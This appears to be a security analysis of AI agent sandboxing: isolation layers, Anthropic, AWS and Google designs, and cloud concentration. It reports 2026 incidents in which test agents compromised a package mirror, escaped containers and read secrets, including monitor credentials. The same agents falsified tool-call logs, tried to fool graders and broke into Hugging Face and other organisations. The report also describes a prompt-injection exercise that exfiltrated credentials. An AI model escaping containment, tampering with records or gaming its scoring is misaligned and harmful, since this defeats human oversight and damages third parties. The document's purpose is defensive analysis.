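gVisor, an open source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and answers the agent's calls itself, making only a limited set of calls to the host. The developers of gVisor say that an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code. They also list things gVisor can't prevent, including a flaw in the container software that starts the agent without gVisor, leaks through the processor, and misuse of anything the sandbox has permission to reach.

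A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which the host treats as untrusted. The processor isolates the virtual machine from the host. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (unrelated to AI monitors), supplies virtual disks and network cards. QEMU, a popular virtual machine monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. AWS wrote Firecracker to replace it for small, short-lived workloads, and kept it to about 50,000 lines by leaving out most devices. Engineers call such a stripped-down virtual machine a microVM.

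Firecracker still depends on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, which adds another 120,000 lines of code. It also uses Linux's scheduler, memory manager and storage code. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted computing base, but they chose to reuse components that had already worked at large scale rather than write their own.

A company can also rent a whole physical machine so its agents share no processor with other customers. The company still depends on the provider's firmware, network and management plane.

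| Isolation layer | What the agent's environment shares | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The kernel and the container software |
| gVisor | The processor and a restricted part of the host's kernel | gVisor's kernel, the host's kernel and the software that starts the sandbox |
| MicroVM | The processor, and host services behind a few virtual devices | Hardware virtualisation, KVM, a small virtual machine monitor and the host's kernel |
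| Full virtual machine | The same, with many more virtual devices | The same, with a much larger virtual machine monitor |
| Separate hardware | The provider's network and management plane | Firmware, network controls and the management plane |

Real products don't always follow this order. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured five products for running agents' code in their default settings. On a demanding workload, the three microVM products made 8, 13 and 25 different system calls to the host, gVisor made 41 and an ordinary container made 62. They also checked 14 kernel features linked to past attacks. Code in gVisor could reach 5 of these features, compared with 7, 11 and 12 in the microVM products and 11 in the ordinary container. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, but a loosely configured microVM may be less of an improvement than one would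 expect.

They also found that developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day they disclosed a flaw. Products that used the software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a new version. A company therefore has to trust the vendor to update promptly, as well as trusting the design.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can do. Anthropic first relied on supervision for Claude Code, its coding agent, which asked the user's permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says they paid less attention as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

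Anthropic later added a classifier that approves routine actions automatically. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude does more than the user wanted, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox and not as a replacement for one.

When Claude writes and runs code in the claude.ai chat service, the code runs on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container with temporary storage. The user's computer is not at risk, but Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers' data could be. The trusted parts are gVisor, the host's kernel, the network settings, the system that authenticates Anthropic's internal services to each other, and the software that manages the containers. Anthropic focused its security review on the newer parts it had built itself, because gVisor had already withstood years of attacks.

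**A sandbox in the user's operating system.** Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, where it needs access to files and commands to be useful. Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets Claude read files and write inside the project folder, and blocks the network by default. Most commands could then run without the user's approval, which cut permission requests by 84%. Anthropic also published the sandbox's source code.

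The trusted parts here are the user's operating system, the sandbox software and a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead this process to run a command outside the sandbox. The user is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

The code that runs when Claude Code starts is also part of the trusted computing base. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's files before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed them by not processing the files until the user agrees.

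In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with an instruction to send out cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeats. Defences in the model check for conflicts with what the user wants, but this instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked. Since the sandbox lets Claude read files by default, protection would probably have depended mostly on the network limits.

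**A virtual machine on the user's computer.** Claude Cowork is an agent for general office work. Many of its users can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The agent could reach a folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

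The trusted parts were the hypervisor, the computer's main operating system, the code that shared the folders and the proxy that filtered network traffic. Containment also depended on which folders the user chose to share, because a compromised agent could still damage anything in them.

### Moving the agent loop outside the virtual machine

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop, or driving program, ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic saw a security benefit in this because no process outside had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

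Anthropic writes that the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to code that Claude runs. That is true of the code, but the loop also accesses files in connected folders, fetches web pages and uses local tool servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that these run directly on the device, where the application's own permission system controls what they can reach. The file and web tools keep working if the virtual machine is unavailable.

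The move therefore added the agent loop, the permission system and any local tool servers to the trusted computing base. For file access and web fetches, it replaced the hypervisor's protection with a check that Anthropic wrote. The word "minimal" seems too generous, even if the change was worth making for reliability. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* points to another exception, which Anthropic also tells users about. Claude works outside the virtual machine when it operates the user's desktop applications.

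Separating the loop from the sandbox can also improve security. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, in which the loop runs outside the sandbox so that the code Claude executes is kept away from credentials. Cowork gained little security from this separation because its virtual machine had never held the user's credentials, and its loop moved onto a computer that held many of the user's files.

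By October 2026 Anthropic had changed Cowork again. New sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default, and only existing desktop deployments can still run locally. The loop and the code share a temporary sandbox, and a proxy outside it filters all network traffic. The credentials for connected services never enter the sandbox. For most work, this removes the user's hypervisor from the trusted computing base and adds Anthropic's servers and the staff who run them. If a session needs a file from the user's computer, it also depends on the desktop application there.

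### Established software and custom proxies

Anthropic reports a failure in Cowork's network proxy, which allowed traffic only to approved destinations. One of these was Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy allowed the upload because it checked where the data was going and not whose account would receive it.

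Anthropic added a proxy that rejects any request to this interface that lacks the session's own token. It put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The drawback is that an agent that took full control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with the proxy, which Anderson's first requirement rules out.

According to Anthropic, the hypervisors, gVisor and the system call filters all held in its products, while the failures came from software it had built around them. Another operator had a similar problem. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the security startup AIR had found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a hosted service for running code. Data could leave through an approved server. *SideKernel* lists Vercel Sandbox among the services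 that use microVMs, so here too the failure was in the network filter, not the isolation layer. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

A widely used hypervisor deserves more trust than a new proxy because many more people have tried to break it. But Anthropic's record only shows that it knows of no failure in the established software, and its agents were mostly trying to do ordinary work. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that an OpenAI model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times, even after the tester updated the software. Anthropic's products use different hypervisors, but a company that expects its agent to look for flaws shouldn't assume that a mature isolation layer will hold.

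### What an approved destination allows

Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in a list of approved destinations as a grant of every function the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of its own list as a filter. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* similarly advises customers to separately protect any databases, programming interfaces and storage drivers that a sandbox can reach, because these are outside the sandbox's boundary. Storage drivers are especially important because they may have privileged access to the host.

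In the coding-agent example, a rule that lets the agent download libraries from the company's own package mirror might also let it publish one, if developers can use the mirror to publish packages. To prevent this, the company would need a rule that covers the type of request and the account making it, or a separate server that only supplies downloads. Under Lampson's rule for confined programs, the customer has to trust every service on the list or confine it as well.

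### How isolation hides the agent from security staff

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious activity. When Anthropic showed Cowork to corporate security teams, they asked why this software couldn't inspect the agent. The virtual machine that contained the agent also blocked the software, so security staff saw a single opaque process.

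Anthropic offered exported event logs but acknowledged that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Its *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, an earlier version of its guide for administrators, also said that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs or the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records. The newer guide says the Compliance API does capture it. That is an improvement, but the customer then depends on Anthropic for the record of what Anthropic's own agent did. Moving sessions to the cloud doesn't help, since the customer's security software can't inspect Anthropic's servers either.

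Some of this lack of visibility is avoidable. gVisor handles the agent's system calls itself and has a monitoring feature that can report signs of an intrusion inside the sandbox. But whoever runs gVisor has to make those reports available, and on a hosted service the provider runs it.

### Agent runtimes at AWS and Google Cloud

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* describes a service that gives each user session its own microVM, then destroys the microVM and clears its memory when the session ends. Google Cloud lets customers choose between gVisor and microVMs on GKE, its service for managing containers. It also offers GKE Agent Sandbox, an add-on that creates sandboxes for agents and keeps some ready so that they can start in under a second.

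| | AWS AgentCore Runtime | Google Cloud's GKE sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation layer | One microVM per session | gVisor or a microVM |
| What the provider maintains | MicroVM isolation, kernel patches and network infrastructure | The Agent Sandbox controller, including its upgrades and security patches |
| Network access | The customer configures it | Agent Sandbox blocks unauthorised access by default, and the customer writes exceptions |
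| Cloud permissions | Any code in the microVM can use the agent's credentials | In gVisor, code needs permissions that the customer grants |
| What the customer must get right | Agent code, permissions, container images, and matching users to sessions | Choice of sandbox, network exceptions, and protection of services the agent can reach |

AWS states without qualification that code cannot escape the microVM. This commitment isn't itself evidence, but Firecracker's published design gives some reason to believe it. The more practical risks are probably in the work left to the customer. For example, AWS doesn't check that a session belongs to the user who asks for it, so if the customer's software mixes up two session numbers, one user could end up in another's session even while the isolation between microVMs works perfectly.

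Credentials are another weak point. Any code in an AgentCore microVM can obtain the credentials for the agent's role, so an attacker who takes over the agent with planted instructions can use every permission the role has. AWS tells customers to keep those permissions narrow, and warns that the policies its command-line tool generates are too broad for production. Anthropic instead tries to keep valuable credentials out of the sandbox, which is safer because it doesn't depend on someone writing a narrow enough policy.

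AWS also suggests placing a gateway in front of the runtime to check who is calling the agent and screen requests. It warns that a caller who can reach the runtime directly bypasses these checks, so the customer has to configure the runtime to accept calls only from the gateway. The customer is therefore responsible for meeting Anderson's second requirement, that the system must always invoke the check.

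Google Cloud's documentation shows why customers shouldn't choose an isolation layer by its strength alone. Google's microVMs give each workload a full kernel and hardware isolation, and they suit agents that generate and run code unsupervised. But they take one to two seconds to start, compared with less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor, and they can't use GPUs. gVisor supports some GPUs but doesn't protect against every flaw in Nvidia's drivers. gVisor also blocks access to the host's metadata service, which can reveal details of the customer's project, while microVM customers have to add a network rule to block it. A company that switched to microVMs for better isolation could lose this protection without noticing.

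AWS can also run agents on machines in the customer's own account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* explains that this option divides responsibility and isolates sessions differently, so a customer can't assume that the guarantees for microVMs apply.

### What operators leave out

Operators choose which failures to describe. Anthropic's account is more believable than most because it includes embarrassing ones, such as the credentials exercise. But outsiders had reported several of the others and might have published them anyway. The account is stronger evidence about the failures it describes than about the parts Anthropic says held. Anthropic doesn't say how many vulnerability reports it received or how long each flaw had existed. It offers an argument, but no test, for its claim that moving the agent loop had "minimal" impact. The 93% and 84% figures come from its own data,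 and it doesn't give the sample size or period.

Operators also can't report leaks they never noticed, so an operator that honestly reports no known leaks may still have had some. Anthropic points out that when a planted instruction makes an agent send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

This makes operators difficult to compare. The AWS and Google Cloud guides describe no incidents, but instructions for customers are unlikely to. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, praised Anthropic's account and complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for him to know how far to trust them. If customers preferred the operator that had published the fewest failures, they would discourage operators from disclosing the information needed to assess them.

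Outsiders can check some of the software, including gVisor, Firecracker and the sandbox in Claude Code, because it is open source. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also show that independent researchers can measure a product without relying on its vendor's description. But they assume that the underlying infrastructure is trustworthy and exclude attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes. When a provider runs those systems, customers have little information beyond the provider's account and whatever becomes public after a failure.

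## The 2026 failures of laboratory test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had escaped a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents left through a server that the company relied on to keep them off the internet. Anthropic's agents had an open connection that nobody had noticed. Both companies then published much more about their failures than cloud providers usually do.

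### OpenAI's test environment

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. Containment therefore depended almost entirely on the test environment.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes that environment. Each run had its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, with rules that varied by task. Some workloads could view web pages through a central cache, while others were supposed to have no internet access.

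The agents still needed packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal mirror that let containers install packages without contacting public registries. The mirror ran Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, and many workloads shared one credential for it. The software company in the coding-agent example uses the same basic design, which is sensible because it reduces direct contact with the outside and makes installation more reliable.

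But this kind of mirror takes requests from agents and makes its own requests to the internet. An agent that could control those outgoing requests would have internet access whatever the container's network rules were. The mirror also wasn't designed to keep its users' activity apart, so it could connect agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. OpenAI had installed it to deliver packages, but it had become part of the security boundaries between agents and the internet and between one agent and another.

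Between May and July 2026, agents compromised the mirror, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

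### Detection and response

OpenAI's report gives this record, with times in UTC:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the mirror, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
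| July 5 | The mirror had gone down under heavy use, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began building a replacement |
| July 7 | No new alert | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
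| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03; agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that day | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym completely and cut network access |
| July 25 | The investigation was continuing | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

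The monitoring tool worked in June. Responders correctly linked its alert to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the mirror to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The failure was in the decision that followed. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the messages or understand why they mattered, although at least two groups of staff had already seen them. The on-call staff and the process for escalating warnings belong in the trusted computing base, as the monitor does, because the run continues if they fail.

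The July 5 response was better but too narrow. Responders removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions they had found and limited the requests agents could make. They then put a fresh copy of the same software back between the agents and the internet. Agents got back online through a different flaw just after midnight on July 8.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on July 13, six days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs. Many of the agents had already stopped early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why.

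The last response took about five and a half hours from the alert to the first stopped run. Less than three hours after the alert, agents were reading the contents of a secrets store. The run continued in June because nobody thought it had to stop. Under a stricter rule set since then, OpenAI expects the staff it pages about its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

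### The trusted components that agents reached

| Component | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Package mirror | Agents gained administrator control in June and again in July |
| Sandbox | Two agents broke out of their containers and took control of the surrounding virtual machine on July 9 |
| Network rules | They refused a direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent went through the mirror instead |
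| Host machine and research cluster | Agents gained administrator access on July 19 |
| Secrets store | Agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the mirror and for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| Identity system and build pipeline | Agents obtained access tokens for both |
| Store of container images | Agents replaced a trusted image; OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran the replacement |

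OpenAI says the events of July 19 played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that neither affected its customers' data or its products. For containment, though, July 19 is more worrying than the attack, because administrator access to the cluster gave agents control of the machines that other safeguards ran on. The agents also held credentials belonging to the tool that had raised the alarm that morning. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to switch the tool off, but the tool's credentials were kept in the same store as everything else, so it was not independent of the system it monitored.

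The network rules show that a control can work correctly and still fail to contain an agent. In 1972 Anderson required that a system always invoke its reference monitor. OpenAI's outbound controls checked traffic that came straight from a sandbox but did not apply the same restriction to requests the mirror made on an agent's behalf. The mirror's failure therefore disabled both the barrier to the internet and the separation between agents, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

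### The rebuild

From July 20, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM and initially denied all outbound network access. OpenAI also blocked the mirror and later removed it from the environment. Responders rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage because deleting the accounts they had found might not remove every foothold.

Removing the package mirror probably mattered most. A microVM makes it harder for an agent to take over the host, but it would not have closed the route to the internet, because any sandbox that can install packages has to reach whatever supplies them.

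OpenAI has since begun limiting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations. It says that high-risk workloads can reach the internet, directly or indirectly, only through a service that supplies cached web content for particular tasks. Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster now surround those workloads, which should not be able to change either set. This design is much better than the old one, but the cache is another shared service that takes requests from agents, so it should be treated with the suspicion that nobody applied to the mirror. No outside party has reported testing the new environment.

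### How far to believe the accounts

Most of the dates above come from OpenAI alone. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues comes closest to an independent check. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

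The investigators and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions about how the agents behaved between June 26 and July 13. It did not cover the May activity, the July 19 compromise, the strength of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's response. Outsiders therefore have good evidence about what the agents did to Hugging Face and why, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of which safeguards failed and how staff reacted.

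Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they worked from records that OpenAI supplied at their request. They started with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. To see how complete this set was, they took a random sample of messages from the mirror and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They succeeded for only 3 of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI later checked and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the activity.

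OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search rule, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them, which is strong evidence that the records are nearly complete. This evidence still relies on OpenAI for both sets of records, but to hide a large part of what happened, the company would have had to remove matching records from each.

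The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

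The two reports disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. In a sample of agents, this was the main motive for about 60%, and about 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' records.

The disagreement about the logs is more important. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". But Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7%. In these, the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, and they expect they missed some.

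OpenAI may have meant a different log or different runs, since the sentence comes from a discussion of cheating in both training and tests. Neither report settles this, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs. For now, their finding deserves more weight because it is more specific and concerns the transcripts that they think a grader would most likely have read.

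The archive of messages may also be unreliable. OpenAI copied it from the mirror on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran the mirror. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages but never succeeded. The investigators think agents probably didn't materially alter the archive, but they couldn't check because they had no transcripts from July 19.

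None of this casts much doubt on the main events. Hugging Face investigated separately, and its records contained the address of OpenAI's mirror and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found. It had already replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI reported them. Conclusions that something did not happen are weaker. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had successfully rewritten its past record, and little sign of agents trying to deceive people, but both findings depend on records that a successful agent would have changed.

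### What tamper-evident logging would have added

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect changes that someone made after the log was written. For OpenAI's environment, it could have worked like this:

1. A recorder on a separate machine receives every command, result and request to the mirror as it happens.
2. It gives each entry a number and a time, adds a hash of the previous entry, and signs the result.
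3. It sends the entry to storage that accepts additions but not changes, under an administrator account that has no connection to the research cluster.
4. Every few minutes it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor.

Anyone who later receives the log can recompute the hashes and compare the last one with the auditor's copy. If an entry had been changed or deleted, the two would differ, as with the Merkle tree in *Right to History*.

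A separate log would have removed several of the investigators' doubts. They could have rebuilt the messages from the recorded requests and confirmed that nobody had altered them on July 19. The log would also have kept the entries lost when containers sometimes reset during the runs, which by one estimate made up 3% to 4% of the agents' activity on the message board. It would have given the exact time of each action, whereas the investigators had to estimate times and check their method against 20 that OpenAI retrieved for them. Outsiders could also have tested OpenAI's assurance that it had supplied unredacted transcripts, although a company that controls the recorder can still omit something from the log in the first place.

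The signing key needs the same protection as the log. If OpenAI had kept it in the secrets store that agents read on July 19, the agents could have signed false entries from then on. They still could not have changed earlier entries without contradicting the hashes the auditor held.

Signing would not have prevented the 96 falsified transcripts. A signature shows only that an entry has not changed since the recorder received it. In the most advanced cases, agents had taken control of software that carried out their commands and reported the results, so the recorder would have signed false reports. To catch this, a company has to compare the log with a second record made somewhere the agent does not control, such as the hypervisor or the network boundary. *Kairos* records at the network boundary, which is a good reason to prefer its approach to logging only what the agent's own tools report.

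Better logs would also have made no difference on June 27, when responders had an accurate alert and let the run go on.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

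All six used environments from Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so no agent had to break the isolation layer. The configuration was the trusted component that failed, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. Lampson warned that excessive access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack, and here an attack at another company prompted the audit. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't detected anything either.

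A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the environment's configuration. Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape or use an unexpected internet connection, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

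In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed because that search did not cover all the transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. By September it thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had acted recklessly. Its researchers had replayed part of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's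 beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

OpenAI's explanation shifted in the same direction. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later understood that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A company's first report on an incident is probably best treated as provisional, especially where it explains causes.

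Both laboratories have also claimed that their newer monitors would have helped. OpenAI says its current system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's result is more informative because it includes a failure, and it shows that a monitor can depend on the honesty of the agent it is judging. Both developers already knew what their monitors had to find.

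### Ordinary failure or new threat

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, regards the incidents as familiar. He argues that OpenAI's case was more about containment than about the attacker, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. OpenAI let many workloads share a credential, gave a shared server a route to the internet and kept running after an accurate alert. Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open, and Claude then got into its victims' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. A competent reviewer could have objected to any of these arrangements ten years ago.

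Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues the opposite, that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies. It calls the attack the first of its kind publicly known to have been designed and carried out by an autonomous agent system. OpenAI likewise argues that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. Its agents found several previously unknown flaws in the mirror. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

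Each side stands to benefit from its own interpretation. A security company sells the established practices, and OpenAI's lapses look more excusable if the threat was new. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a specialist in Linux containers, takes a middle position. It says it is unsurprising that small flaws combine into a serious one, but much more surprising that agents are already good at finding such combinations.

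McKerchar seems right about what companies need to fix, but the agents' abilities give companies less time to fix it and make smaller weaknesses dangerous. After a human break-in, a company that closes the known flaw and revokes stolen credentials often has weeks to make further fixes, but OpenAI had about two days after taking those steps on July 6.

The number of attempts matters as much as skill. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. Because the agents could exchange messages, one success was enough for all of them. A weakness that a company might reasonably ignore when a few employees use a system can become a near-certain failure in a large evaluation.

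The same arithmetic applies to better-behaved models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software from its coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This suggests that the stripped-down test conditions made these attacks much more common. But even at the lower rate, a test with tens of thousands of runs could produce an escape if the environment allowed one. Closing the internet connection properly is not always an option, either. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

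## Provider failures and the concentration of trust

After the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic could at least search their own records, but a company that rents its platform usually can't search the provider's records. Many other customers also share the platform, so one fault at the provider can weaken the containment of many agents at once.

### How few suppliers there are

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. The figures come from Synergy Research Group, which tracks cloud spending.

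| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX/xAI | Not in the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | Not in the top ten | 2% |

The three largest cloud providers together took 61% of the market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the same figure for 2023, so the market is no more concentrated than it was then. But because the market has grown, that share is now worth about $102 billion a quarter, up from about $41 billion in 2023. The newcomers add less independence than their shares suggest, because Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' clouds.

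Ownership of AI chips is about as concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is approximate because it leaves out some owners and compares chips by their specifications.

Most of that computing power comes from chips designed by Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the same five companies accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. A serious flaw in Nvidia's firmware, or a leak of its root keys, could therefore affect most large clouds at once. The main alternative is Google's TPU. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that shipments, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Wider use of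 TPUs would reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia, but a customer who rents one from Google depends on Google for both the chip and the cloud.

The leading laboratories' models run on the same few clouds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists one of the company's most capable models as available on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, as well as Anthropic's own platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its customers, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google offers its Gemini models on its own cloud.

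### Buying a whole deployment from one company

The software company in the coding-agent example could buy almost everything listed in its table from AWS. AWS sells access to Claude models, one of which could act as the agent and another as the monitor. AgentCore supplies the runtime, and its gateway checks tool calls against Cedar policies. AWS also provides log storage, a secrets store and the identity system that controls who may change any of these.

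An administrator with broad enough permissions in the company's AWS account could alter all of this deployment's safeguards, even though a diagram would show them as separate. An intruder who took over the administrator's account or AWS's own management plane could do the same.

Using another laboratory's model as the monitor is a good idea because models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes. But if the company buys both models through the same cloud account, both still depend on the same identity system.

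### Common-mode failure in numbers

Suppose a policy engine, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss one in 100 harmful actions, and their mistakes are unrelated. One in a million harmful actions would then get past all three (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

Now suppose that all three rely on one identity system, which an intruder controls in one case in 1,000. The intruder can rewrite the policy, pause the monitor and sign in as the reviewer, so every safeguard fails. The chance of joint failure becomes:

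1/1,000 + (999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.001001

That is about a thousand times as likely as before. The same invented numbers show which improvements would help:

| Arrangement | Joint failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 1 |
| All three share an identity system | About 1,001 |
| All three share it, and each safeguard is ten times more reliable | About 1,000 |
| Two share it, and the third has a separate identity system that is just as reliable | About 12 |

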